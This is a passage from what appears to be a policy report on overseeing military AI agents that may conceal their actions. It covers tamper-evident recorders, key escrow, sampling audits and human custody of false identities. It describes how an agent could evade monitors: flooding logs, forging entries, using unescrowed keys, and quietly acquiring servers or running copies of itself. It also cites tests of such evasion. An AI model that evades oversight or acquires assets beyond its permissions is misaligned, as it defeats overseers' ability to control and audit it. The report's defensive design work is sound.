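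Heavy traffic can also cause gaps. Jing's log lost records when several programs wrote at once. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, depending on the task, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. An agent might exploit this by producing thousands of harmless events around the one it wanted to hide. The recorder should count the entries it drops, and the concealment tool should stop working until the recorder has caught up.

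### Platforms that must stay silent

An underwater drone may have to store its records and deliver them when it returns, because any transmission during the mission could reveal it. Schneier and Kelsey describe an offline version of their scheme in which couriers carry the starting messages on diskettes. Technicians could similarly load the first key into the drone's recorder before launch and collect the log afterwards.

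The basic log needs little storage. The *Agent Flight Recorder* of Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) uses 512 bytes per event, so an agent that produced one event a second would fill about 44 megabytes a day. Copies of images and files would take up much more. If the storage fills up, the recorder should not overwrite old entries, and the agent should lose its permission to conceal but still be able to steer the drone home.

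Drones that already exchange signals can help protect one another's logs. In another version of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines send each other the latest hash from their logs, and each stores what it receives. If one drone returns with a log that ends at entry 30, but another has stored the hash of the first drone's entry 40, overseers know that at least ten entries are missing. If a drone never returns, overseers still lose most of its record, because the other drones store only hashes.

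### What recording costs, and who has tried to defeat it

Recent systems show that recording itself can be fast. PunkGo is Zhang's system for recording agents on a user's own computer.

| System | Measured cost or limit | Interference considered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Researchers' changes to stored logs |
| PunkGo | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions a second | Agents without administrator rights |
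| NovaFabric | At most 61.6 uploads a second; 1% took over 26.8 seconds | Three kinds of change to finished records |
| Nitro | Up to 2.2% of log data lost in stress tests | Intruders who gain administrator rights |
| Dai and colleagues' independent record | 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks, or 2.78 times as they stored it | A lying harness, and a model that knew the rules |

The times are typical values for one event or action, and are tiny compared with the seconds a model may take to reply. Large numbers of agents are a bigger problem. If 1,200 agents, as many as in the Hugging Face incident, shared one PunkGo recorder, it could keep up only if each agent acted at most once every three seconds on average.

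Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain detected 90% of the changes. It missed those at the end of the log, because no later entry contained a hash of the last one. The recorder caught these too when it stored a summary of every 100 entries. But the researchers made the changes themselves, and they say the design does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

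Dai and colleagues came closer to testing an agent that interferes. They gave an AI model their comparison rules and the independent record, then asked it to add false items to agent logs without detection. In each of two rounds, it added one item to each of 50 logs. The comparison software caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the sentence had appeared at all. They changed the software so that each recorded sentence could account for only one entry. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

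That model was editing finished logs of programming tasks that took at most seven minutes. A military agent might attack the recorder itself during a mission lasting weeks. Before deployment, the army should give an agent with the same tools a full description of the recorder and tell it to carry out a forbidden act without leaving a record. The testers should watch from a system that the agent doesn't know about, since the recorder may not show them whether the agent succeeded.

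## Escrow: who holds the record, who may open it and how much is read

A complete record of a secret operation lists its targets, tools, false names and mistakes, so it is the document an enemy would most like to steal. But if the army protects the record by letting nobody read it, the overseers learn nothing from it. Escrow is a compromise in which outside parties hold the record and open it only under stated conditions. The operators keep a working log for their daily reviews, and the escrowed copy lets someone else check that log.

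### Splitting the key among five custodians

If the recorder encrypts the record, the army can store copies at several sites with little risk, but someone still has to keep the key. A single custodian might lose or sell it. Giving copies of the key to five custodians protects against loss, but an intruder needs to steal only one.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method works because two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. For a three-of-five scheme, a computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key.

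Suppose the key is 42, although a real one might have 77 digits. The computer picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and calculates:

*q*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*² (mod 101)

"Mod 101" means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The five custodians receive the values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. If the first three custodians meet, they can calculate where the parabola crosses the axis:

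*q*(0) = 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Without the third custodian, the other two know only that the key equals the missing share minus 48. That share could be any number from 0 to 100, and so could the key. Every value is equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help them find the key.

If each custodian is available with probability *a*, the probability that at least three of the five are available is:

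10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵

The same formula gives an intruder's chances if *a* is the probability of compromising each custodian. The table assumes that each custodian is unavailable 10% of the time and that an intruder has a 5% chance of compromising each one.

| Who must take part | Overseers can open the record | An intruder can open it |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 90% | 5% |
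| Any one of five | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| All five | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

These figures also assume that the custodians fail independently. If all five keep their shares on the same type of device, one flaw could expose every share. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the intruder's chances under the three-of-five scheme from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Similarly, a general with authority over three of the custodians could order them to open the record, and an attack on a city where three of them work could make it unreadable.

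Any three of the five custodians can open the record, and any three can keep it shut by refusing, since only two would be left. No branch of government should therefore hold three shares. Two could go to the executive branch (the army's cyber command and the Defense Department's inspector general), two to legislative committees and one to a court. Shamir recommended such schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". A judge could hold a share without being cleared to read the record, because one share reveals nothing.

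An intruder might collect shares one at a time over several years. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new random curve through the same key and issue new shares. Someone who stole one share in January and two in July could not combine them if the shares had changed in between. The custodians must destroy the old shares, because any three of them would still reveal the key.

When the custodians rebuild the key, somebody briefly has all of it, so they should do this on an offline machine that erases the key afterwards. The army should also use a different key for each day of the operation, so that opening one day's record doesn't open the others.

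### Committing to a secret act without revealing it

Even when the key is split, the operators can still give the custodians a false record, or later deny that a record ever existed. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem in American courts. Judges issue sealed orders that require technology companies to give the police a suspect's data, and often forbid the companies to tell the suspect. Judge Stephen Smith had complained that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary seals become permanent.

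In the system that Frankle and colleagues designed, judges, police and companies post to a public ledger, a list that they can add to but not edit. They post commitments, which fix what a document contains without revealing it. An army could use commitments for concealment as follows:

1. Before the concealment tool deletes lines from an enemy log, it writes its usual audit entry, *m*, and draws a long random number, *ω*.
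2. It posts the hash *c* = H(*m*, *ω*) to a ledger that the overseers keep, and places *m* and *ω* in escrow.
3. When the custodians open the entry, the overseers recalculate the hash. If it differs from *c*, someone has changed the entry.

Without the random number, an enemy who saw the ledger could guess likely entries, such as "agent enters the depot's server", and hash each guess until one matched. Hashes may also become easier to break as computers improve, and nobody can take back copies of the ledger that others have already made. Frankle and colleagues suggest that national security may need a stronger commitment, one that stays secret however much computing power an enemy has.

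Before anyone opens the record, the ledger can also show that an act followed the rules. Frankle and colleagues do this with zero-knowledge arguments, which prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The police can prove, without showing the email address in their request, that it is the one a judge approved. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, they can prove only that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

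That second kind of proof would suit a list of permitted targets. An intelligence officer would post a commitment to each address on the list, and the executor would later prove that the address it used matches one of those commitments. An overseer could check the proof without learning which target the agent attacked.

In Frankle and colleagues' tests on one computer with 16 processor cores, each proof was 287 bytes. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one against 1,000 commitments took about a third of a second. An army could therefore handle the checks, but an agent in a hurry couldn't wait for the slowest proofs before each act.

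Frankle and colleagues' system can also add up figures that participants want to keep private. Each judge splits a number into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts, which together calculate the total without seeing any judge's figure. Calculating the total for 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds. A legislative committee could use this method to learn how many times all the army's agents had deleted logs, while each unit kept its own number secret. Frankle and colleagues warn that publishing totals too often could reveal details about individual cases.

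The commitments themselves can also reveal information. In an area with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that the local judge had approved any surveillance. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting a higher court post on the judge's behalf, or using signatures that show only that some judge in a group signed. An enemy who saw an army's ledger might notice a burst of entries before an attack. The army could keep the ledger on a closed network and post a fixed number of entries each hour, most of them dummies.

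Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology cannot force people to log what happened. If the police and a company collude, they can post nothing or post consistent lies. The researchers rely on judges to notice missing entries when the data appears as evidence in court. An agent's secret operation will probably never reach a court, so an army depends much more on recording events in a way that neither the agent nor its operators can interfere with.

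### When the custodians must open the record

The rules for opening the record should be written before the operation starts, when nobody knows whom it will embarrass. Here, opening the record means that a few cleared people read it, not that the army publishes it.

| Condition | What the custodians open | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as a year after the operation | The whole record | Officials forget the date or keep postponing it |
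| An incident, such as evidence that the agent entered a hospital's server | The days around the incident | Nobody outside the operation hears about the incident |
| An inspector's demand | The entries the inspector selects | The commander obstructs the inspector, or a dishonest inspector asks for too much |
| Loss of contact with the agent | Everything since its last verified report | The enemy causes the loss by jamming the agent's signals |

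A fixed date is the only condition for opening the record that doesn't require anyone to suspect something. Frankle and colleagues would require judges to post at least the date each seal expires, so that the public knows when to ask for the document. A judge who refuses may then have to explain why. The army's custodians should likewise open the record on the fixed date unless at least three of them vote to postpone it, in which case they should post the new date and the reason to the ledger.

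An inspector should not have to justify a demand for records to the commander, because the reason might reveal what the inspector suspects and give the commander time to prepare an explanation. The custodians can guard against a dishonest inspector by recording every demand and limiting how many days of records he can open without further approval.

Each mission needs its own deadline for treating silence as loss of contact. A decoy server that has been silent for an hour may need attention, but an agent built to report as little as possible, as the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE, could be silent for weeks. Whatever the deadline, the custodians can open only the entries that have reached them.

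### The case against escrow

Cryptographers have argued against escrow since governments first sought keys to private communications. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) recounts how American officials were promoting an encryption device called the Clipper Chip in 1993. Trusted third parties would also hold the device's keys and could give them to the police when the law allowed. Most of the same researchers criticised such schemes in a 1997 report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson and colleagues), and returned to the subject in 2015, after the American and British governments again asked for access to encrypted messages.

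Abelson and colleagues object to escrow mainly because it creates a target worth attacking. Anyone who steals the keys can read everything they protect, and so can a dishonest employee of the organisation that holds them. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that both are impractical because police want access quickly, which requires the keys to be available at all times.

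Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy. Messaging systems with forward secrecy delete each key after use, as a forward-secure log does, so there is no key left to hand over. Escrow makes software more complicated too, which creates more room for mistakes. Abelson and colleagues expected that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access features, and that testing would be harder because the police would use the features secretly.

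In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote both reports, showed that a Clipper Chip user could forge the data the police needed to find the right key. The receiving chip would still accept the message, but the police could not read it. An agent that encrypted its own log could similarly use a key that no custodian holds. The recorder should therefore encrypt the log, and the custodians should regularly test that they can open a dummy entry.

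Two intrusions into telephone networks support the critics. In one, in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The network's exchanges, made by Ericsson, included functions for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, which would have shown its staff which taps were active. The intruders installed hidden software that used the wiretap functions directly and kept their commands out of the exchanges' logs. Engineers discovered the software after a faulty update by the intruders stopped some text messages from arriving.

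In the second case, Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. Abelson and colleagues described an earlier case in which Chinese hackers reached Google's database of surveillance targets.

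In Greece, intruders used an oversight tool to spy, and nobody was monitoring the tool because its management program was missing. An army's escrow could fail in the same way if its custodians recorded what the agent did but not who opened the record. Every opening should therefore create an entry in a ledger that no single custodian controls. The Salt Typhoon case suggests that this ledger needs protection too, since an enemy who read it would learn which operations had worried the inspectors.

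### Why a log is easier to escrow than a conversation

Some of the critics' objections are weaker when the army escrows its own agent's log. An inspector can usually wait a day or two, so the custodians can keep their shares offline, which Abelson and colleagues thought impossible for police access. The army also only needs to build and test a few recorders, rather than change every messaging program in the world. And it doesn't have to decide which foreign governments deserve access, which Abelson and colleagues considered possibly the greatest obstacle.

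The log can also keep much of the benefit of forward secrecy. The recorder encrypts each day's entries with a public key, which cannot decrypt them, and the custodians hold shares of the matching private key. So an enemy who captures the recorder cannot read earlier entries, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

A stolen log key also lets an intruder read only past records. The intruders in Greece, by contrast, could listen to calls live because they controlled a working part of the telephone exchange. To keep this difference, the army must never use a log key to protect the agent's live communications or to give the agent orders.

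But the escrowed record remains a valuable target. Even a year-old log could show an enemy which of his contacts were false and how the agent had avoided detection. The army can limit the damage if the record were stolen by replacing material that overseers don't need, such as the code of its hacking tools, with a hash. It can also delete the record once nobody may demand it any longer. Some risk will remain, and for a few operations a commander may reasonably conclude that the record would be too dangerous to keep, in which case the agent should not have permission to conceal.

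### Cleared overseers and their limits

The people who read the record need security clearances. The United States already has rules for overseeing its most secret military work. A special access program restricts classified information to a named group of people, beyond the usual limits. Under section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, the Secretary of Defense reports on these programs to the congressional defence committees every year, briefly describing each one and giving its main milestones and its past and expected costs. A new program cannot start until 30 days after the committees are notified.

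The secretary may leave information out of the report if including it would harm national security. The department must then give that information to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. This keeps some elected overseers informed, but they can discuss what they learn with few people.

The law also requires information mainly about money and progress. A committee could learn that a program had cost $40 million and met its milestones without learning that an agent had wiped a hospital's logs. The committees can ask for more, but they need to know what to ask for, and most of their information comes from the department they oversee. Frankle and colleagues report a similar problem at the secret court that approves national security surveillance. The court has complained that it has no independent way to tell whether agencies obey its orders.

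The Defense Department's inspector general can investigate in more detail. But the secretary may stop an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Under the proposed scheme, the secretary could therefore block an inspector's demand even if three custodians were willing to open the record. The committees should be able to demand an opening themselves, and a notice that the secretary has stopped an inspection would be a good reason to do so.

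### How much of the record to read

Overseers who read everything would need a large staff and would spread the secrets among more people, so they will usually read a sample. If they read a random fraction *f* of the entries and the log contains *m* forbidden acts, the probability that they read at least one of those acts is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

Overseers who read a 5% sample of the log have a 64% chance of finding at least one forbidden act if there are 20, but only a 5% chance if there is only one. To raise the chance to 95%, they would need to read about 14% of the log in the first case and 95% in the second.

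The formula holds only if readers recognise a forbidden act when they see one. If they recognise only half, the 5% sample gives them a 40% chance of catching at least one of 20 acts, and a 2.5% chance if there is only one act. Overseers should also pick entries from across the whole operation. If all 20 acts happened on the same day and the overseers read every entry from 5% of the days, they would have only a 5% chance of choosing the right day.

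Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated violations than a single serious one. Overseers should read every entry of the most dangerous kinds, such as deletions on a server that civilians also use, and sample the rest. The recorder, not the agent, must classify each entry. Sampling every mission also helps. If an agent commits one forbidden act per mission, reading 5% of the entries from each gives about an even chance of finding at least one such act by the fourteenth mission.

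The overseers should choose the sample only after the log is final, or the operators could alter the chosen entries first. Zhang's PunkGo shows how to check a few entries without opening the others. It arranges a log as a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one hash is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, a custodian supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof needs 14 hashes, which take up only 448 bytes.

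An administrator with full control of the computer could still rebuild the whole tree around a false entry, or show different versions of the log to different overseers. So the custodians should each receive the final hash and compare their copies before drawing the sample at random.

Even a small sample takes a lot of work to read. An agent that produces one entry a second makes 86,400 a day, and 5% of those is 4,320. At a minute each, they would take 72 hours to read, or nine people working eight hours each. Software can sort the entries first, but someone still has to examine those it flags and some of those it doesn't.

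Recent evidence from the Pentagon raises doubts about whether enough people would be available. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's rules for responsible AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers projects that include automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO surveyed ten officials, each about one project. Three said they "don't know" whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

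EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the other seven said monitoring would take place. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025 and cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. It also asked about monitoring AI systems' outputs in general, not about monitoring agents with permission to conceal. Still, if an official responsible for an ordinary AI project doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it, an army cannot assume that someone will read the log of a secret project.

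The office that promotes the rules is short of staff too. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the department's components solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a charter setting how often it must meet. The Pentagon agreed, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

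## Human custody of false identities, accounts and relay servers

An escrowed record covers only the accounts and machines that the army knows its agent is using. An agent that can set up its own identity, rent a server and keep the password can work there unrecorded. It could store copied files, exchange messages with other agents or run a second copy of itself. Agents have already invented identities in tests without being told to, so the army should not assume that an agent will use only the identities it is given.

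A false identity has many parts. If the agent writes to an enemy procurement officer as the sales manager of an invented trading firm, the firm needs a registration, a bank account and a website with its own domain name. The manager needs a mailbox and probably a phone number. The agent's traffic should also pass through a relay server, a rented computer that hides where a connection starts. Control of one part can give control of others. For example, whoever owns the domain can redirect the firm's mail and collect any password resets sent there.

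Under human custody, the agent can act as the sales manager without owning that identity, just as an employee can drive a company van without being able to sell it.

### From creation to retirement

Custody of the sales manager's identity would go through six steps:

1. **Create.** Two custodians register the firm, open its accounts and rent the server, under a permission that covers the operation.
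2. **Register.** Before anyone uses the identity, they list its name, every account tied to it, the suppliers, the costs and the renewal dates.
3. **Lend.** The agent asks to use the mailbox for one purpose. If the policy gate agrees, the agent receives a credential that works for four hours and only for writing to two listed addresses.
4. **Reconcile.** An auditor compares the suppliers' own records of logins and spending with the register.
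5. **Revoke.** When the four hours end, or as soon as someone raises an alarm, the custodians cut off the agent's access.
6. **Retire.** The custodians close the accounts, recover any remaining money and wipe the server. They keep the register entry so that an inspector can still connect the name with the army years later.

The agent should never see the mailbox's password. A broker, a program the custodians control, can log in and pass messages between the agent and the mailbox. The agent's credential works only with the broker. Unlike the single-use approvals for deleting logs, this credential covers a whole session, because a conversation may need many messages.

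Changing the password is not enough to revoke access, because someone logged in to a mailbox can often add a rule that forwards all mail elsewhere, or create an access key that keeps working after the password changes. The broker should let the agent read and send messages but block the settings pages, and the custodians should check for new forwarding rules and access keys after each loan. They should also rebuild a relay server from a clean copy between loans, after saving whatever the overseers need from it.

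Reconciliation compares the uses that the custodians approved with the records of the bank and the mail provider. If the firm's account starts the week with $2,000 and the custodians approve $640 in payments, it should end the week with $1,360. If the bank reports $1,290, somebody has spent $70 without approval, which could rent a small server for months. If the register lists 12 loans of the mailbox and the mail provider reports 13 logins, somebody has used the mailbox without a loan. The bank and the mail provider should send their records straight to the auditor, so that neither the agent nor the custodians can edit them.

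### Secrets that stay with the custodians

Four kinds of secret would let an agent keep an asset after its loan ended, or acquire new ones.

| Secret | What the agent could do with it | What it gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Root credential (the master login for a server or account) | Add users, switch off recording or lock the custodians out | A limited login that expires |
| Payment authority | Rent servers or pay people that nobody has registered | A form for requesting a payment to a listed recipient |
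| Domain ownership | Redirect the firm's website and mail | The use of one address, through the broker |
| Recovery address or phone number | Reset a password after the custodians have changed it | Nothing |

Custodians could give these secrets away by accident. If they used the sales manager's mailbox as the recovery address for another identity, an agent that borrowed the mailbox could take over that identity too. Anyone with the private key to digital currency can spend it. Unlike a bank card, a key can't be cancelled, so if an agent copied one, the custodians would have to move the money before the agent spent it.

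Retiring a false identity can also expose old secrets. If the custodians let a domain lapse while an account still uses an email address there, a stranger could buy the domain and reset the account's password. The custodians should close the accounts first and keep paying for the domain for some years.

### The Yellow Fruit affair

The US Army found out in the 1980s that a cover business can escape financial control even when people run it. Time's *The Secret Army* describes Yellow Fruit as a secret unit responsible for making sure that the Army's other special operations units kept their secrets. *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money* (Gerth, 1987) reports that in 1983 Yellow Fruit set up a company in Virginia called Business Security International. Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan ran the company, which posed as a private security firm. The Army advanced him about $157,000 for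 expenses and required him to account for the money.

That year two of the unit's officers complained that Duncan was using phony receipts to cover nearly $90,000 in missing funds. The Army asked Colonel James Longhofer to investigate, although he had worked with the same special operations group. He initially concluded that the accusers could not prove their case. Time reported that the accusers reached more senior officers with help from the head of a rival secret unit. The Army later court-martialled Longhofer on charges that included failing to investigate thoroughly.

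A court-martial also sent Duncan to prison in 1986, but a separate civilian case over three of his expense claims failed. A jury acquitted him over an $8,400 aircraft charter, and the trial judge dismissed the charges over $56,230 of electronic equipment. The jury convicted him on charges over a $796 airline ticket, which he had obtained with a frequent-flyer certificate. In April 1987 an appeals court reversed those convictions because the judge had wrongly instructed the jury on whether it mattered who owned the free ticket (Wilkins, 1987, *United States v. Dale E. Duncan*).

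After investigating for two years, the Army still could not account for all the unit's money. A Pentagon official told Gerth that the unit had also opened a Swiss bank account that the Pentagon had no records of and that might have been used to buy arms for Nicaraguan rebels. Ten days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Story of a Pentagon Secret Swiss Account Unverified* (1987) quoted a source close to the inquiry as saying there was no evidence that the account existed. So more than three years after the unit closed, the Pentagon could not say for certain whether the unit had owned a Swiss bank account.

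A register would have given auditors a list of approved accounts, though it would not have made anyone honest. Bank statements would have been better evidence than the receipts Duncan submitted himself. A military judge in a related case said the Army had chosen its methods "to cut off the ability to find the money". An army that let an AI agent open accounts and report its own spending would have the same problem, and a larger one if it had many agents.

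The register must also be open to someone outside the army. Another secret unit of the period used a refrigeration company in Panama as a front. Time reported that Congress had approved $90 million for a special operations office without learning that $20 million went to set up that unit. Even if the unit's commanders had kept perfect records, Congress would not have known to ask for them.

### How the FBI controls front businesses

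The FBI has long had stricter rules for the false identities and businesses it uses in criminal investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992) let the head of a field office approve an ordinary undercover operation for six months, renewable once, with a usual spending limit of $40,000. FBI headquarters must approve a front business (a "proprietary" in the guidelines) after review by a committee of FBI employees and Justice Department lawyers.

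The committee can recommend an operation only by consensus. If a Justice Department lawyer objects on legal or ethical grounds, the FBI must consult the Assistant Attorney General. If the Assistant Attorney General also objects, only the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General can approve the operation. The lawyers don't work for the FBI, so its investigators cannot order them to agree.

Headquarters must also give approval before an operation leases property, deposits government funds in a bank or uses its earnings to cover its expenses. An approval lasts at most six months. When the operation no longer needs its earnings, they go to the Treasury. If the FBI closes or sells a front business worth more than a set amount, it must report this to the Attorney General and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO.

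These rules cover most of the custody cycle, but they assume a person will use one false identity for months. Supervisors review that person's conduct "from time to time". An agent might send more messages in a day than an undercover officer does in six months, so its custodians would need to reconcile its activity at least daily. Emergency approvals would also need shorter deadlines. The FBI lets a field office start an urgent operation and apply in writing within 48 hours, and an agent could use hundreds of identities in that time.

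Some evidence suggests that the FBI's approach works. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance* found comparatively few breaches of the undercover guidelines in 2005 and judged the FBI's oversight generally effective. But FBI investigations often lead to trials, where defence lawyers can question how investigators behaved. The guidelines exclude foreign intelligence work, and a military agent's false identities would rarely come before a court.

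### Why custody did not save the CIA's websites

Adversaries may detect a false identity even when the organization that controls it manages it carefully. Until 2013 the CIA communicated with some of its informants through websites that looked like amateur pages about football, fitness or Star Wars. Typing a password into the search bar opened a hidden message window. The agency gave each site to only one informant so that one informant's capture would not expose the others, according to Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), who investigated the system for Reuters.

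But the sites resembled one another. The CIA often bought hosting space by the dozen, so many of the sites had consecutive network addresses. A page's code labelled the search bar "password" and included the words "message" and "compose". The informant Gholamreza Hosseini used Iraniangoals.com, and another informant had Iraniangoalkicks.com. Iran arrested Hosseini in late 2010, and he spent nearly a decade in prison.

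Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, started with one site from a defunct CIA covert communications network and used public archives to identify 885. Its *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reported that apparently fictitious American companies had registered some of the network's blocks of addresses. The group believed a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was running. Santilli's *CIA 2010 covert communication websites* later described finding a few hundred likely sites by starting from nine that Reuters had published.

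Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran and China had compromised the system around 2011, and that more than two dozen sources in China had died as a result. According to former officials, the CIA did not fully realise what had happened until 2013, after many informants had gone missing. The agency declined to comment on the system.

A simple calculation shows how much the similarities mattered. Suppose an enemy has a 0.1% chance of finding any particular site. If the 885 sites have nothing in common, he will find about one on average. If any site leads him to all the others, his chance of finding the whole network is:

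1 − 0.999⁸⁸⁵ ≈ 59%

Custody can make this worse, because a register is easier to keep when every identity has the same supplier, payment card and website template. Custodians' routines can also leave a pattern. If all loans end when the shift changes, dozens of supposedly unrelated people will appear to stop writing at the same time.

Software can search the register for identities that share a supplier, an address block or a registration date, so that the army can find these similarities before an enemy does. A separate team should receive one identity and try to find the rest from public information, as Citizen Lab did. The army should divide the register by operation and encrypt each part under a different key, because an enemy who stole the complete register wouldn't need to look for patterns.

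### Proposals for AI case officers

In September 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed that intelligence agencies use AI to help recruit and manage human spies. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* describes how one system could play many false identities, each with its own history, social media profiles and forum posts, and hold hundreds of conversations at once. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, an officer authorises an AI system to approach a foreign researcher on a technical message board under an invented identity. The officer takes over about a week later, when the researcher seems willing to talk further.

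SCSP wants a human to make the final choice of targets, decide whether to recruit them and approve any dangerous task. The system should log every message and a short reason for sending it. A "Responsible Officer" would answer for each operation, and a "Digital CI Officer" would separately check for counterintelligence risks, such as an enemy using the AI to trap its operators. Justice Department lawyers would review the deceptive tactics once, and oversight officers could inspect the records without warning.

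These controls on what the system decides and records are sensible, but the main recommendations set no rules for who should hold the identities' passwords, recovery addresses or money. This gap is serious because SCSP also expects that, as digital currencies become more common, the AI will adjust payments to spies according to what they deliver. An AI able to send those payments could also pay for a server. Under human custody, the AI would propose an amount, an officer would approve it and a custodian would send it.

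A single legal review of tactics would also miss problems with particular identities. For example, an AI that built an identity around a real scientist's name and work could harm that scientist, even if lawyers had approved the tactic of posing as a researcher. The FBI's guidelines require committee review if an operation is likely to involve false claims about a third person's activities without that person's consent. SCSP developed its proposals through research, workshops and consultations with outside experts, and reports no trial of the controls.

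### Staffing the custodians' desk

Agents work at night, so a custodian must always be available to lend an asset or cut one off. If each custodian provides 35 productive hours a week, covering one post for all 168 hours takes 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people, or about five. If two people must approve each loan, it takes 9.6, or about ten. The army would need this many people even if the agent made only one request a night.

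Approving a pool of assets in advance could reduce the number of decisions humans have to make. Suppose the custodians create 200 mailboxes for one operation and let the agent borrow up to five at a time, for four hours each. Software then lends out each mailbox without asking a human if the request matches the permission.

| | Lending one by one | Pre-approved pool |
|---|---|---|
| What humans approve | Every loan | The assets, their purpose and the limits |
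| Usual delay | Minutes | Seconds |
| What a hijacked agent could hold | One mailbox | Five mailboxes |
| Most use it could get after lending stops | 4 mailbox-hours | 20 mailbox-hours |
| Likely weakness | Tired custodians approve without reading | Assets created together look alike |

The last two figures assume that the custodians let current loans run out. If the custodians revoke the loans at once, the agent loses access sooner under either method. Pools suit mailboxes and relay servers, which the custodians can replace cheaply. Bank accounts and front businesses should still require individual approval, because an agent could use them to acquire other assets.

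### Thousands of identities

One objection is that people cannot keep up with an agent that uses thousands of identities. If 5,000 identities each needed one loan a day, and a custodian spent three minutes on each loan, the work would take 250 hours a day. That would require 50 custodians working five hours a day, or 100 under the two-person rule. At that pace, they would probably soon stop reading the requests carefully.

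With pools, software could handle routine loans and refer unusual ones to the custodians. If it referred 2% of all loans and each referral took ten minutes, the custodians would have about 17 hours of work a day. One post staffed around the clock could handle that, which would take five people, or ten under the two-person rule. The software would make most of the lending decisions, but humans would still own the assets, set the limits and be able to cut off a whole pool at once.

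Creating the identities would take more work than lending them. If each took two hours to set up and lasted 90 days, maintaining 5,000 would require about 22 people, so the army would be tempted to let the agent create its own. The agent could safely draft a life story or a website, as long as a custodian opened the accounts and kept the secrets. But one model might write all 5,000 life stories in a similar style, which an enemy could learn to recognise.

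An army that cannot provide enough custodians should use fewer identities. SCSP suggests that one officer could oversee dozens of AI-driven approaches to possible spies. If each approach needed an hour a week, an officer with 35 productive hours could oversee 35, and 300 would need about nine officers.

Custodians can control only the identities they lend to the agent. An agent inside an enemy network may steal an employee's password and work under the employee's name, and the army cannot own or revoke that account. The army can still require the agent to report each stolen login to the recorder before using it, and can treat the login as an unregistered asset that expires when the task ends. Auditors should also search the independent traffic records for accounts and servers that are missing from the register. Those records may not exist on an enemy's machine, so the agent could use a stolen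 account without the custodians finding out.

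## What the limits cost the mission

If an agent reported everything it did as it happened, its overseers would miss little, but an enemy might detect the reports. The limits can also delay the agent, block actions it should take, expose the secret to more people, create a record worth stealing and take up staff time. The harm depends heavily on the mission, since a control that barely hinders a decoy server could reveal an underwater drone to an enemy.

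### How much an agent can report unnoticed

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a limit on how much a radio can send without revealing that it is transmitting. In their model, an enemy listens but does not jam, and both the enemy and the intended receiver hear random background noise of steady average strength, called additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN). The sender has *n* channel uses, short time slots that each carry one signal value. The amount of data it can hide grows only with √*n*, so a hundred times as many slots carry ten times as much hidden data.

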